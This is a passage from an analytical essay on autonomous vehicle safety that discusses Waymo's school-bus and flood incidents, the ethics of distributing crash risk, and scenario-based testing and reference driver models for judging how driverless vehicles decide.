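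It did not show up in crash statistics afterwards either. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in October, so the rate was about 0.8 citations per million miles, slightly higher than Waymo's rate of injury crashes. Some passes, including the first, led to no citation. By late January, Austin's school district had recorded 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Michigan Public (2025), citing the district's letter, reports that one vehicle drove past while a student was still in the road.

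Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that none of the incidents involved a collision. The lack of collisions is reassuring about what happened, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the behaviour was. By the rule of three, 23 passes without a collision are compatible with up to about a 13 per cent chance of hitting someone on each pass.

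Waymo and NHTSA have used the fleet's mileage to argue in opposite directions. When Waymo announced the recall, it said its vehicles had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Earlier, when NHTSA opened its evaluation, it had thought it highly likely that the Atlanta incident was not the first, because the fleet drove so far.

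The incident of 12 January had a different cause. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Reordering the software's priorities would not have prevented the mistake, because a person had misjudged what was there.

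The cause of the other incidents after the fix is still unknown. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will try to establish it through its query. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total, outsiders can't calculate whether the violations have become less frequent per mile.

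### What developers settle beforehand

Developers decide in advance where a vehicle may go, how fast it may drive and how good its software must be before release. These choices can lower the crash rate without improving the decisions the vehicle makes on the road. Riggs, of the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's vehicles keep to the speed limit in school zones, where many people do not. A speed cap makes crashes less severe even when the planner reacts badly.

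Waymo's response to the flood was a change of this kind. According to Transport Topics, Waymo limited its vehicles' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, as an interim measure. In the formula that adds up crashes over situations, this reduces P(x), the frequency of the situation, but does not change P(crash | x), the probability of a crash in that situation. Flood incidents should become rarer, but a vehicle that meets deep water may behave as it did before. Waymo was still working on a full remedy in May 2026.

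School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked for a similar restriction: no robotaxi rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service at those times in Texas because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Five of the first 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo's 5 November letter about those fixes, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, though some of the vehicles may not have received the new software by then.

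The recall report also gives a rare view of how a company decides when to act. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the school-bus fix outside the normal schedule. On 2 December, its Safety Board considered information including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The vehicles stayed in service for the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the installation. Whether that was too long is a judgment about acceptable risk. A crash rate could inform that judgment, but it couldn't show that Waymo had made it.

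### Networks without separate parts

Dividing a decision into layers makes most sense if the software has matching parts. An end-to-end planner may not have them, since it may never produce a list of objects or compare several options. The question of which options it considered may then have no answer.

Most of the other questions can still be asked about a network's behaviour. Yang and colleagues' method of editing a pedestrian out of the scene works on any network that accepts images. Investigators could similarly estimate trade-offs from the paths a network produces. But they can no longer identify the part that failed. For example, they can establish that a network does not respond to people beside market stalls, but may not be able to tell whether it fails to detect them or predicts that they will stay where they are.

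Learned planners may need this sort of questioning even more, because developers often judge them by totals. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* scores a simulated vehicle 1 if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A vehicle that waits at a junction until time runs out gets the same score as one that hits a cyclist. The paper also reports collisions and completed trips separately, which distinguishes the two cases, but these figures still measure outcomes.

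Within weeks, Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus behaviour to a change in prediction and a conflict between two instructions. This is good evidence that the layers correspond to identifiable parts of Waymo's learned software, which runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States. The engineers may not have found every cause, though, because most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after the fix.

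Even in software with separate parts, faults do not stay within one layer. Uber's car had a gap in its object classes, a prediction method that depended on stable labels, and a pause its developers had added on purpose. Fixing any one of these might have saved Herzberg. The layers are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to assign each crash to a single cause.

### Are these cases too rare to matter?

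Some writers think cases like these get far too much attention. *Skeptic* mentions the school buses among incidents that become symbols of danger, and argues that autonomous vehicles should be compared with human drivers. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, points out that driverless Waymo vehicles were not at fault in their first two fatal crashes, or in a third crash that police recorded as causing a serious injury. In the third crash, a driver fleeing the police ran a red light, hit a Waymo vehicle and another car, and then struck two pedestrians.

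This is sound as an argument about total harm. The school-bus and flood incidents injured nobody, so they don't affect Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. Uber's and Cruise's failures did terrible harm, but they did not involve Waymo's software.

Rarity is a weak reason to dismiss unsafe driving behavior. Waymo vehicles received 0.8 citations per million miles for passing school buses, which is close to their rate of injury crashes, and researchers study those crashes despite their rarity. A low total also doesn't help engineers find the fault. For example, Cruise's crash rate could not have shown that the vehicle's behavior after an impact needed to change.

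It is fair to ask for a human comparison here too. Waymo said in December 2025 that its fix had made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses, and human drivers do perform poorly around them. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin, three of them after the Waymo vehicle had stopped and before it asked for help. Testing Waymo's claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's vehicles and human drivers each encounter, and how many they pass. Austin's bus cameras provide only the number passed, because they record only vehicles that fail to stop.

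## If fewer people are hurt, does it matter how the vehicle decides?

A supporter of autonomous vehicles can accept every point about flooded roads and school buses and still think they matter little, because the vehicles hurt fewer people. A cautious estimate is that Waymo's vehicles have half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers, which means the fleet has avoided about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. Anyone who objects to how the vehicles decide has to explain why the objection should matter despite that reduction.

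### The safety argument

The safety argument, as philosophers call it, usually holds that autonomous vehicles will crash, injure and kill less often than human drivers do, so society should adopt them. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, quotes Daniel Hicks, who considers it perhaps the most widely cited reason for developing these vehicles quickly and using them widely.

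Lundgren argues that society can justify the broad use of autonomous vehicles only if they are at least as safe as vehicles with human drivers. Lundgren gives this requirement priority over dilemmas about whom to hit in a crash. Few crashes involve a real choice of victim, so good safety requirements could save many more people than good rules for making that choice. The rules would also be unnecessary if the vehicles turned out to be too dangerous to allow.

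A vehicle that fails the criterion should stay off the road, but passing is not enough to justify allowing it on the road. Applying the criterion also requires further decisions, such as what to count. Roundabouts have more crashes than four-way crossings but fewer severe ones, so the better choice depends on whether a city wants to reduce crashes or deaths. Lundgren cites an estimate that vehicle pollution kills more Americans than crashes do, so a crash count leaves out much of the harm that traffic causes.

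Another decision is what to compare the vehicles with. Human error causes about 93 per cent of American crashes, and much of it is drink-driving, speeding and distraction. Alcohol locks and speed limiters could prevent many of these crashes, so Lundgren thinks the fair comparison is with future human-driven cars that have such equipment.

Koopman and Widen describe a related problem they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a new car's automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes, while its automated driver causes a few extra ones. The car may still be safer than the average car, which lacks the braking system, even though it would be safer still with the automated driver switched off. They cite Goodall's analysis of one driver-assistance feature, which estimated that the crash rate was 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off. A large subsidy is unlikely in Waymo's case, because the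 reductions in the Swiss Re study barely shrank when Waymo was compared with newer cars.

### Choosing for a whole fleet

The safety argument is stronger for a developer than for a human driver, because a driver decides for one car at a time, whereas a developer decides how thousands of cars will act in thousands of similar situations. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the difference with a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in preferring the certain rescue.

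Now suppose someone must set one policy for 100 independent cases of this kind. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. A planner following the equivalent policy would score each path by its expected harm and accept small gambles that reduce total harm across the fleet.

The calculation depends on the cases being independent. The vehicles in a fleet share software, so one wrong estimate of how pedestrians behave in fog would worsen many risky decisions at once.

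Thoma leaves open whether developers must take the fleet's point of view, and thinks the answer may vary with the context. If a car acts on behalf of its user, perhaps it should show the caution that a thoughtful person would show in a single case, even though the results across the fleet will then almost certainly be worse.

Someone who takes the fleet's point of view can also consider more than a single crash rate. Thoma's designer maximises the expected value of a function that scores outcomes, and that function could weight a pedestrian's injury differently from a passenger's. Himmelreich argues in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that, because the fleet is so large, a small change in software would affect everyone on the road. "Algorithms become policy", and a city or a society therefore needs to agree on them.

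Himmelreich gives the example of a Portland study, which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white ones at crosswalks, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. A planner that learned from human drivers could learn this behavior. Because waiting injures nobody, the disparity would not show up in the planner's crash rate.

### Who bears the remaining risk?

Ordinary driving also divides physical risk among people. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent for positioning a car within its lane. The car is in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A crash with the truck would probably be worse, so the middle car moves slightly towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never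 agreed to the arrangement.

Following distance can have a similar effect. If a vehicle leaves extra room behind heavy vehicles because they are more dangerous to hit, a larger share of its crashes will involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may have lower incomes. Goodall shows how unfair this reasoning can become with the example of a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the vehicle only minimises harm, it will always hit the one with the helmet.

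Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans where a self-driving car should position itself between two other road users, with 99 positions to choose from. The instructions said that a collision was very unlikely, that moving closer to a road user made a collision with them more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest total chance of a collision.

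The researchers varied the number of people in the other cars, sometimes replaced one car with a cyclist, and asked some participants to imagine being inside the self-driving car. Each participant judged one of 29 situations. The study included the 1,807 people, out of 4,104, who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

On average, participants moved the car modestly towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. When the split changed from one person on each side to five against one, they moved the car by about 9 of the 99 positions. People who imagined themselves as passengers chose much the same positions as everyone else, so they accepted a higher chance of dying to protect a fuller car. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, by contrast, people preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. Participants' choices were not simply a result of misunderstanding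 the risks, because when Krügel and Uhl asked 51 of them where a crash was least likely, they put the car almost exactly in the middle.

An invented example shows how such a shift affects the statistics. An empty autonomous vehicle passes a million times between a car with five people in it and a car with one, and whenever it hits one of them, everyone in that car dies. Moving away from the five-person car halves the chance of hitting it but doubles the chance of hitting the one-person car.

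| Position | Collisions with the full car | Collisions with the lone driver | All collisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Closer to the lone driver | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The second position causes 25 per cent more crashes and 25 per cent fewer deaths. A regulator who counted crashes would prefer the middle, while one who counted deaths would prefer the second position, as the participants did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't just want to minimise crashes, but little evidence that they object to minimising deaths. The totals also don't show whether doubling the lone driver's risk is fair.

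Only the cyclist results suggest that participants cared about more than the number of deaths. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a lone car occupant, although a collision would kill either of them. The difference could be due to chance with one person on each side, but it was clearer when the other car held four or five people. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the extra room might be justifiable because cyclists put other people at less risk.

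People who judge autonomous vehicles by total harm have a good reply to most worries about how that harm is distributed. If an autonomous vehicle endangers the driver of a small car less than the average human driver would, that driver is better off and can complain only about getting a smaller share of the benefit. Separate statistics for each group can show whether any group is worse off, and Waymo's injury figures for pedestrians and cyclists show large improvements. A European Commission report cited by Koopman and Widen recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls, and that vehicles help correct existing inequalities in risk. A comparison with human drivers can't show whether a fleet shares the benefit fairly, because human driving provides no standard for how to share it.

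### Should people who create a danger bear more of it?

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that people responsible for a danger should bear more of it than people who merely happen to be nearby. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver is too close to stop, and can only hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking back to work. Steering would risk one life instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong because the students' recklessness created the danger. If the three are instead marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent onto a road open to traffic, Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one man, because the runners could not have known about the danger.

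On this account, people are liable to bear a risk, even if they are not to blame, when they acted voluntarily, could have known that they might create a dangerous situation, and could have avoided doing so without giving up too much. Kauppinen applies this to a man whose well-maintained autonomous car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or fall into a ravine with him inside. He chose to use a machine that can kill people, so by default the car should endanger him rather than her. But because his responsibility is slight, the software might choose at random, with an 80% chance of risking his life and a 20% chance of risking hers.

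Kauppinen considers an objection from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who think that such a user has done nothing different from other users and is simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but does not make it fair to make the sunbather bear the harm instead. Another difficulty is that a passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of driving probably puts pedestrians in less danger, so it seems odd to treat that choice as a reason for the passenger to bear more risk.

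There is also a practical problem, because the software would have to distinguish reckless runners from misdirected ones almost instantly, and Kauppinen doubts that vehicles will be able to do this in the near future. But Kauppinen accepts that the injustice might be tolerable if such cases are rare enough and the safety benefits large enough, which is most of what the safety argument needs. This does not settle how a vehicle should weigh its passengers' safety against other people's. Developers can decide that without software that can tell whether a runner is reckless, and Tolksdorf and colleagues' three planners differed in this trade-off.

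### Two rules from the German Ethics Commission

The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set both a requirement about total harm and limits on how vehicles may decide. Koopman and Widen quote the requirement, which would allow licensing only if automated systems promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This requirement is known as the positive risk balance, and German carmakers in particular have adopted it as their main standard.

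One limit is the ban on choosing whom to harm in an unavoidable crash. According to a summary by the transport research centre iMOVE, the ban rules out distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or gender. Koopman and Widen observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the car industry usually singles out the positive risk balance from the commission's proposals.

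Even if such crashes happen, a positive risk balance can't show whether a vehicle obeys the ban. Suppose two fleets are identical except in crashes where the vehicle must hit one of two pedestrians. One fleet chooses at random, and the other always hits the older person. Each of these crashes injures one person in either fleet, so both fleets injure the same number of people over any given distance.

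Sorting the victims by age would eventually expose the second fleet, but it could take many years. Five older victims in a row would be fairly strong evidence, since a fleet that chose at random would produce that result only one time in 32. If such a crash happened once every 500 million miles, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year, about Waymo's recent pace, would take more than 12 years to have five.

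Limits of this kind can lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen propose that a vehicle in an unavoidable crash may reduce the harm it is about to do, but may not redirect it at anyone who was not already in danger. Under this rule, it could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that this is probably not the best policy if the only goal is to save the most lives, but defend it as a workable rule until people agree on a better one.

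Taken literally, their rule also conflicts with Kauppinen's view. The car heading for the sunbather would not be allowed to drive into the ravine, because its user is not yet in danger. Two vehicles could therefore follow different, carefully defended principles and have the same positive risk balance.

### Do rare dilemmas reveal anything about ordinary driving?

These examples resemble the trolley problem, and researchers disagree about how useful such cases are. Between 2016 and 2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Moral Machine website collected answers to crash dilemmas from people around the world, partly to inform how developers program vehicles. Lundgren, like Roff, objects that real vehicles act on uncertain information, and adds that people's preferences about guaranteed outcomes may not carry over to risky ones.

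Goodall criticises the trolley problem too, but values it as a test of general rules. A vehicle will hardly ever have to choose which of two motorcyclists to hit, but a rule that would make it choose the one wearing a helmet might also lead it to leave helmeted riders less room in ordinary traffic.

Even a correct answer to a dilemma may not tell developers what to program. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to devote half the training data to unavoidable crashes, so that the car learns to hit one person instead of five. The other wants to leave those crashes out, because training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right, the car that saves the most lives overall will occasionally hit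 five people instead of one. Someone who saw this might wrongly conclude that its developers did not care how many people were hit.

### A good average and a careless act

Courts judge drivers on what they did in a particular crash, not on their averages. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk while the person in the driver's seat sleeps, as the manufacturer has encouraged. A human driver who did this would probably be negligent simply for breaking the traffic law. Forty years of perfect driving do not excuse one drunken crash, though a good record may reduce the penalty. Koopman and Widen write that nobody who saves 1,000 lives gets "a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold software to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible.

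A court decides who is legally responsible for a particular death, while a licensing authority decides whether the roads will be safer with the fleet than without it. The authority can be right to license a fleet that halves deaths even if the manufacturer owes damages for one of the remaining crashes. Koopman and Widen do not refute this, and their own requirements include a positive risk balance. But they show that a manufacturer should not be able to defend a careless act by citing the fleet's good average safety record.

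The American regulator, NHTSA, also tends to seek recalls for specific dangerous behaviour, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's total effect on safety. One recall covered Tesla software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen think that even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and made the roads safer overall, people would probably still see the software as unreasonably risky because it automates lawbreaking. They say a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

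### Reasons that people could accept

Many specialists take a more flexible view of traffic law. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The researchers showed the experts a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but it is illegal to cross the double yellow lines to enter it.

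Several experts said the car should overtake anyway. Only one explicitly said it should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was the only one who specialised in automated vehicle law. Those in favour of overtaking mentioned traffic flow, emissions, the passenger's comfort and the stress on a cyclist with a car close behind. Experts cited safety both for and against overtaking, since some thought overtaking was risky and others thought holding up traffic was. Across all the interviews, Suryana and colleagues identified 13 kinds of reason. The experts consistently put safety first and often treated obeying the law as something other reasons could outweigh.

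The study applies a theory called meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people involved. In the video, those people include the passenger, the cyclist and any drivers waiting behind. Kauppinen draws on a related idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, roughly that an act is permissible if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. By this standard, a vehicle that squeezes past cyclists to save two seconds drives badly even if it never hits one, because cyclists could reasonably reject a principle that allows it.

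The interviews are weak evidence of what the people affected would accept. Suryana and colleagues chose participants for their expertise, not to represent cyclists or passengers. They also asked what the car would do, so opinions about what it should do came only from experts who volunteered them.

Other research suggests that people judge driving by more than its results. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* describes a study in which 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged the morality of low-stakes driving decisions. The driver's character, obedience to traffic rules and the outcome all affected their judgments. The researchers found no difference between utilitarians, who might be expected to care only about outcomes, and supporters of other ethical theories. However, the participants judged human drivers. A vehicle has no character, and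 the nearest equivalent is its developers' intentions.

### Permission to deploy and good driving

It can be right to allow a fleet on the road even if some of its driving is bad. Similarly, people who pass a driving test are allowed to drive, though some will drive selfishly. The decision to deploy should depend mostly on total harm. Keeping a much safer fleet off the road until it divides risk fairly would leave people with human drivers, who injure more people and don't divide risk fairly either.

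Koopman and Widen would object to judging a fleet by total harm alone. They define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, and a positive risk balance is only one of them, so a fleet could halve deaths and still be unacceptable. This view is convincing when a fleet puts a vulnerable group in much greater danger than before, but it is harder to defend when a breach is minor and waiting for a remedy would lead to many deaths.

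People also disagree about how much safer a fleet needs to be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that a 10 per cent improvement on human drivers is enough. They contrast it with the work of Liu, Yang and Xu, who found that people might tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes makes its vehicles between five and six times as safe by that measure.

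Once a fleet is clearly safer than human drivers, comparing it with them does little to help its developers choose between new versions. If two versions would injure the same number of people, as planners A and B did, safety is no reason to reject the fairer one. The choice is harder when the fairer version would injure more people. Regulators and the public may disagree about how many extra injuries are too many, but to weigh those injuries against the gain in fairness, they need to know how each version treats different people in the same situation.

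## What can staged tests and comparisons with a model driver show?

A regulator who wants to know how two versions of a vehicle's software treat different people in the same situation can stage that situation and watch what each version does. A crash rate sums P(x) × P(crash | x) over every situation x that a fleet encounters. A staged test estimates P(crash | x) for one chosen situation, without waiting for it to occur on the road.

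A staged test can easily distinguish planners C and D, which had identical crash records. A tester puts a canvas stall beside a crosswalk on a closed track, sends each vehicle past it, and sees that only one slows down. The test might take an afternoon, but someone first has to suspect that stalls matter.

### Testing one scenario at a time

Engineers call this scenario-based testing. A scenario is a type of situation that a few numbers can describe, such as the gap and the difference in speed when another car cuts in. Choosing specific values for those numbers gives a test case. Developers find scenarios by studying records of human crashes and near-crashes, reviewing their own test driving, and asking engineers what could go wrong. They run many of the cases in simulation and check the simulated results on a test track.

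Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer who questioned Waymo's data, leads a University of Michigan programme designed to let outsiders test autonomous vehicles without access to their software. The programme has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test checks each skill separately, like a driving-licence exam. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle in simulated traffic for whole trips and estimates its crash rate.

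To build the cut-in exercise, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded driving. For each combination of gap and speed difference, they calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. They left out cases that required almost no braking and cases in which no driver could have avoided a collision. They sampled the rest, most densely where the vehicle would have to brake harder than 99 per cent of the recorded drivers did.

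Liu and colleagues tried the programme on Autoware.Universe, open-source Level 4 software that many researchers use. They ran each case three times, and one collision in any run was enough to fail the exercise. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 exercises. This table shows a selection of the results.

| Exercise | Runs | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in ahead | 108 | 0% | Pass |
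| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 252 | 0% | Pass |
| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 150 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 273 | 3% | Fail |
| Vehicle merges into a roundabout | 222 | 46% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 153 | 71% | Fail |
| Person crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% | Fail |

The score of 6 out of 14 treats the left turn, where Autoware had 7 collisions in 273 runs, as the same failure as the last exercise, where it had 78 in 99. The two exercises with people crossing are the most informative. Autoware never hit anyone at a crosswalk, but usually hit people who crossed elsewhere. Uber's test car had a similar weakness in 2018 because its software could not class anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. Autoware's fault must lie after perception, in a layer such as prediction or planning, because Liu and colleagues bypassed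 its perception software and gave it the true position of every object. So a black-box test can narrow down where a fault is, even though it doesn't identify the cause.

### What a pass proves

By the rule of three, 150 runs without a collision are compatible with up to a 2 per cent chance of hitting a person in cases of that kind, which is too weak a result to justify licensing a vehicle on its own. Liu and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar cases with slightly different gaps and speeds. A pass in a harder case covers a smaller range of similar cases. Once these ranges cover enough of the scenario, the researchers certify the skill at a stated confidence level, which was 95 per cent in the Autoware trial. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

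Their own results cast some doubt on this assumption. In simulated traffic, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. A sample of cases could easily have included the positions on either side and missed the one where Autoware got stuck. Learned planners may be even less regular. Yang and colleagues' six models changed their paths more when a scene was dark than when a pedestrian disappeared from it.

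A pass also covers only the skills tested. The 14 exercises represent types of crash that made up 63.3 per cent of crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. Only the traffic-light exercise was designed to test compliance with a traffic law, and none includes a stopped school bus. Liu and colleagues recommend adding more exercises on local traffic law.

### Building traffic that makes mistakes

The Driving Intelligence Test is meant to find faults that nobody has listed. The researchers based its simulated traffic on models of ordinary driving fitted to recordings. Such models rarely produce the mistakes that lead to crashes, so the researchers added some. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This leads to dangerous cut-ins, red-light running, and badly judged turns.

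The researchers then repeatedly adjusted how often each kind of mistake happens until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The resulting simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for drivers in Michigan. Because the researchers had tuned the traffic to crash data, this match is weak evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically in other respects. For example, it doesn't show how people would behave around an autonomous vehicle. They might cut in front of it more readily if they expected it to brake.

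At about three crashes per million miles, a tester would wait a very long time for anything to happen. The software therefore looks for moments when a nearby vehicle could cause a crash, and makes that vehicle's dangerous move much more likely. It corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

estimated crash rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ W(x) × P(crash | x)

W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

Here n is the number of simulated trips, P(x) is the probability of a sequence of events in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. This technique is called importance sampling. If someone runs a red light at one junction crossing in 100,000, and the test raises this to one in 100, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. A vehicle that crosses 10,000 junctions in the test, meets 100 red-light runners and hits 20 of them has an estimated rate of 20 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or two crashes per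 million crossings. In ordinary traffic, it would have needed about 500,000 crossings to have one such crash.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Its estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues say it may not perform as well as a commercial system such as Waymo's. The simulated conditions were also mild, with daylight, no rain and a 30 mph speed limit.

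The main output of this test is a crash rate, and as with other crash rates, many different ways of deciding could produce the same one. But the testers can replay every simulated crash. The laps also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. One was the roundabout bug, which Autoware's developers fixed when they heard about it. Another was that when Autoware had right of way and a car forced its way into a roundabout, Autoware did not slow down until the car was in its path.

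Bypassing perception made the simulation easier to build, but it also ruled out perception failures, such as missing a half-visible object near a crosswalk at night. An end-to-end planner has no list of objects for testers to fill in, so they would have to generate realistic camera and lidar data. If the vehicle then failed, they would need to work out whether the planner or the simulated data caused the failure.

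Track tests avoid that problem but allow far fewer runs. The Michigan researchers sent a Tesla Model 3 towards a dummy car and a dummy child moving on low robotic platforms. The Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance software passed all ten cases. Even if we treat those cases as a random sample of similar ones, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. The researchers present the trial as a demonstration that their method works on a track, not as an assessment of the Tesla.

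### Near misses and common sense

Testers can also measure how close a vehicle came to a collision. The most common measure is time to collision, which is the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes course or speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The measure misses some obvious dangers. A car 2 metres behind another on a freeway at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap is not closing. For paths that cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time instead, the interval between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other arriving.

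In the crosswalk exercise it passed, Autoware usually waited several seconds after the person had gone. In 6 of the 150 runs, however, it entered the crossing less than a second behind the person. A collision count doesn't distinguish those 6 runs from the rest. Liu and colleagues object to both extremes, because close passes make people hesitate around the vehicles and unexpectedly cautious braking can cause rear-end crashes.

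Near misses are better evidence of how a vehicle drives than of how often it will crash. A vehicle that reacts very quickly may be able to leave small margins safely, as in Feng and colleagues' simulation, where the vehicle with the lower crash rate kept smaller gaps. But margins matter even when they don't predict injuries, because a cyclist still experiences the close pass, however quickly the vehicle can react.

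*From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas et al., 2021) proposes a broader test. When a human learner takes a short driving test, the examiner presumes that the learner has enough common sense to handle everything the test leaves out. De Freitas and colleagues argue that examiners should not presume this of autonomous vehicles. They would keep the purpose of trolley problems, which is to learn about someone's values from a choice, but replace the fatal dilemmas with realistic driving situations and include these in testing on the rules of the road. For example, a tester could block a lane with a fallen branch and see whether the vehicle crosses an empty centre line, waits indefinitely, or squeezes past a cyclist. Someone would still have to decide which of these responses is sensible.

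### How a reference driver model works

One way to set a pass mark is to ask what a good human driver would have done. A reference driver model is a computed model of how an attentive, competent human would respond, and investigators can apply it to a staged test or a real crash. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Reconstruct the positions and speeds of everyone involved.
2. Replace the autonomous vehicle with the model driver, usually at the same place and speed.
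3. Fix the moment when an attentive person would recognise the danger, and add a reaction time.
4. Calculate what happens when the model driver brakes or steers as hard as a person realistically would.
5. Compare the result with what the autonomous vehicle did.

If the driver only brakes, the calculation is short:

(impact speed)² = v² − 2a × (d − v × t)

Here v is the approach speed, d is the distance to the person when the danger appears, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. For example, a car might be travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) and able to brake at 7 metres per second squared when a person steps out 15 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in half a second stops in time, but one who takes a full second hits the person at 5.5 metres per second, or about 12 mph. How well the autonomous vehicle compares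 with the model driver therefore depends heavily on the reaction time the modellers choose.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle rules for many countries, has published models of a "competent and careful" driver. According to Suryana and colleagues, the models cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and "cut-outs", in which that car leaves the lane and may reveal an obstacle. A vehicle that outperforms the model counts as safer than a competent and careful human. Suryana and colleagues point out that these cases are ethically straightforward, because everyone benefits if the vehicle avoids the crash. The models don't specify how long a vehicle should wait behind a cyclist, a case in which one person benefits at another's expense.

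### The Santa Monica crash

Waymo has its own reference driver, a model human called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on"). NIEON is always attentive and never tired, so it sets a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash benchmark. In January 2026, Waymo cited a model of a fully attentive driver to defend its vehicle's conduct in a crash.

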